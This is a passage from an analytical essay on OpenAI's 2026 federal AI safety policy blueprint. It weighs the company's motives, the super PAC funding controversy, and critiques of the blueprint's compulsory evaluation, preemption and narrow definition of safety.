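Reports differ on how the industry received the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Heads to Capitol Hill, White House for Meetings* (2026) described the order's light touch as something "the industry is rallying around". But a person familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor that the order "didn't achieve what a lot of companies were hoping for", and that companies were growing impatient as states moved ahead of federal preemption. Both accounts can be true, because companies liked that the order put no duties on them but disliked that it did nothing about state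 laws.

The White House did not immediately respond when Politico asked about OpenAI's plan. Its later actions partly indicated its position, since it kept the review officially voluntary but relied on CAISI to test GPT-5.6.

### What OpenAI stood to gain

Khan observes that most of the early commentary was about why OpenAI had written the paper. Charitable commentators thought OpenAI had accepted that regulation was coming and wanted safety rules it could work under. Sceptics thought it wanted lighter or more favourable rules and had presented them as safety measures.

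Two industry analysts quoted by CSO Online viewed the plan differently. Shreeya Deshpande of the research firm Everest Group called it a "credible middle path between voluntary commitments and licensing", provided that CAISI, the assessors and the enforcement were good enough. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research warned that compliance-heavy rules favour the largest developers, who help write the thresholds and audit templates that everyone else has to follow. Gogia said such rules can look like a sign of maturity while protecting those developers from competition.

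The table sets out the interests that can be read directly from the proposals.

| Proposal | What OpenAI could gain | What it could cost OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | One set of frontier rules instead of several | Congress would first enact duties that go beyond most state laws |
| No power to block a release | Control over its own launches | It must publish findings that it may dislike |
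| Compulsory evaluation | Rivals cannot skip the test | Its own launches may have to wait |
| Audits and assessments | Fixed costs that weigh more on smaller rivals | Outsiders examine its internal use of models |
| No blanket safe harbor | Nothing obvious | It stays exposed to lawsuits over severe harm |

Gogia is right that compliance costs can weigh more heavily on smaller labs. Only the yearly audit is limited to "large" developers, while the evaluation and the periodic assessments depend on capability, whatever the company's size. In a hypothetical case where compliance costs $20 million a year, a lab with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it, and one with $200 million would spend 10%. But a newcomer that can afford to train one of the most capable models has probably raised far more than its yearly revenue, so a $20 million bill is unlikely to keep it out. OpenAI (2026) promised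 in its June 3 policy agenda to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few", and where the thresholds are set and who pays for the tests would show how serious that promise was.

The planned stock market listing does little to explain OpenAI's proposal, because it could be a motive for almost any proposal. A company about to sell shares might want no tests, so that nothing delays its products, or predictable tests, so that investors know what to expect. OpenAI was also less certain to list soon than some critics assumed. In late June, Semafor relayed a *New York Times* report that the company was considering a delay.

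Some of the sharpest criticism of OpenAI's motives also concerns a different paper, its economic proposals from April. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, linked those proposals to the pressures of an impending stock market listing. Fortune (2026) reported that many readers were asking how much to trust what OpenAI says. OpenAI had offered the proposals as a starting point for discussion. The blueprint refers back to them but is much more specific, with duties that Congress could write into a bill, so the complaint that the April paper was vague doesn't automatically apply to it.

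The best evidence for the charitable reading is that OpenAI asked for a compulsory test when it could have just praised the June order, which made review voluntary and required no licence. That would be a strange request from a company that only wanted the lightest rules available.

A sceptic can answer that OpenAI is offering Congress a testing mandate with no start date in exchange for preemption of state laws. This is plausible, and it would explain why the paper came out just after an order that left those laws in place, but it is an inference about what OpenAI's executives were thinking.

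OpenAI's later actions support both readings. In July Lehane called many provisions of the draft House bill "worthy of support", although the bill combines preemption with voluntary testing. In September OpenAI backed four California bills without getting preemption in return. The bills cover independent evaluation, auditor standards, screening for biological threats and children's use of chatbots. But Stanciuc reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of them that same week, so OpenAI may have given up little by backing those two.

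Lehane has also said that an important role for government "gives confidence to the public" about AI, a reason that serves both the public and the company. Senator Gary Peters told Semafor in June that the public had "turned against AI", which would worry any company selling it. On balance, the record fits a company that has accepted regulation and wants to shape it. Outsiders can't tell from these documents whether safety or business mattered more.

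### The super PAC

The sceptics' more concrete evidence is political money. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate that spending with candidates. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC network backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The network planned to support AI-friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back.

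Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Their combined $25 million is about a third of the $75.8 million the super PAC had reported by June 30. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. If both sets of figures are right, these four people supplied nearly all the money.

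In 2025 the super PAC Leading the Future and its nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption. Leading the Future also spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who helped lead the RAISE Act, but it told CNBC that it supports the act and wants a national framework.

OpenAI answered its critics in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published the day before the date on the blueprint. The company wrote that it had made no donations to super PACs or candidates, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It also denied directing Leading the Future or having any view into its operations.

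Transformer found omissions in the post, which does not mention that Lehane was among those who advised on setting up the network. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project, and later that the "corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI denied that it or the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI, and said Lehane had no current involvement.

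Federal filings can't show whether OpenAI funded Build American AI, because the group doesn't have to disclose its donors. The Brockmans' money and Lehane's early advice are documented, but the only evidence of company funding is Leamer's statement, which two denials contradict. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, accused OpenAI of "outright lies", a stronger claim than this evidence supports. The evidence much better supports the complaint that OpenAI was less than candid.

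None of this shows that Leading the Future shaped the blueprint. If anything, its positions moved after OpenAI's did. OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed the stronger SB 315. Build American AI later endorsed SB 315 too, but only after it had passed. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had opposed the bill. The timing could reflect OpenAI's influence, or both organizations could have seen that state safety laws were succeeding.

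OpenAI's staff disagreed with their president on this. One employee told Transformer that staff pressed Lehane about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May. By July, seven employees had given more than $215,000 to a rival group, Guardrails Alliance, which is less than 1% of what the Brockmans gave. Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates for AI safety, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Political money is therefore as much a reason to discount Anthropic's framework as OpenAI's blueprint.

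### Mowshowitz and Khan

Mowshowitz said the blueprint "exceeds expectations a lot" and called it a serious proposal, or at least a serious starting point. He thought OpenAI had not been fully candid with readers about the danger, but he welcomed the blueprint's open discussion of RSI and its support for a stronger CAISI, which he considers plainly necessary.

His approval is conditional. Besides real enforcement and narrow preemption, he wants a federal law that goes further than SB 315, and he would abandon the deal if bargaining kept weakening it. He also fears that politicians would pass a modest law and consider frontier risk solved. He wants the blueprint to be OpenAI's actual position, "including that of the PACs it supports". OpenAI would reply that it supports none, but that is unlikely to satisfy him while its president's money pays for advertisements against the people who write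 safety laws.

Mowshowitz asked whether the deal was worth taking, while Khan went through the paper clause by clause to see what putting it into practice would require. Khan calls the paper one of the first comprehensive frameworks that a frontier developer has put before policymakers. But Khan thinks its greatest value may be in showing how much work officials still have to do, since most of the duties depend on measurements, definitions and assessors that don't exist yet. Whistleblower protection is among the few parts Congress could easily enact, because financial laws such as Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank already provide models.

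Khan describes the compulsory evaluation as a "well-funded government red team" (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) with a disclosure requirement attached, which in Khan's view brings "mandatory" close to "advisory". More precisely, the test is mandatory but acting on the result is optional. This is still a change from the June order, under which both are optional.

Khan's most original criticism is of OpenAI's narrow definition of safety. The blueprint covers catastrophic risks but leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, which drive most AI regulation and cost companies money every year. Khan finds the choice defensible, because a catastrophe would come from the risks the blueprint covers, but also convenient for OpenAI. One argument for the narrow scope is that it may leave more state law in place, since OpenAI would preempt state laws only on the risks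 its framework covers.

Khan also doubts that CAISI could learn to evaluate models, write standards, certify assessors, coordinate agencies and measure RSI all at once, since each task is scientifically immature and needs the same scarce experts. OpenAI partly anticipates this objection by asking that CAISI take on new responsibilities gradually. But it also wants CAISI to treat RSI, the least understood of these areas, as an urgent priority.

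OpenAI ends the blueprint by warning that democracies have a "narrowing window" to build these institutions. Khan agrees that the matter is urgent but worries that the urgency might lead Congress to adopt a company's ready-made design instead of weighing the details itself. Preemption would be especially hard to undo. OpenAI writes that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must determine the rules. Khan takes this to mean that lawmakers need enough expertise of their own to do more than ratify a company's draft.
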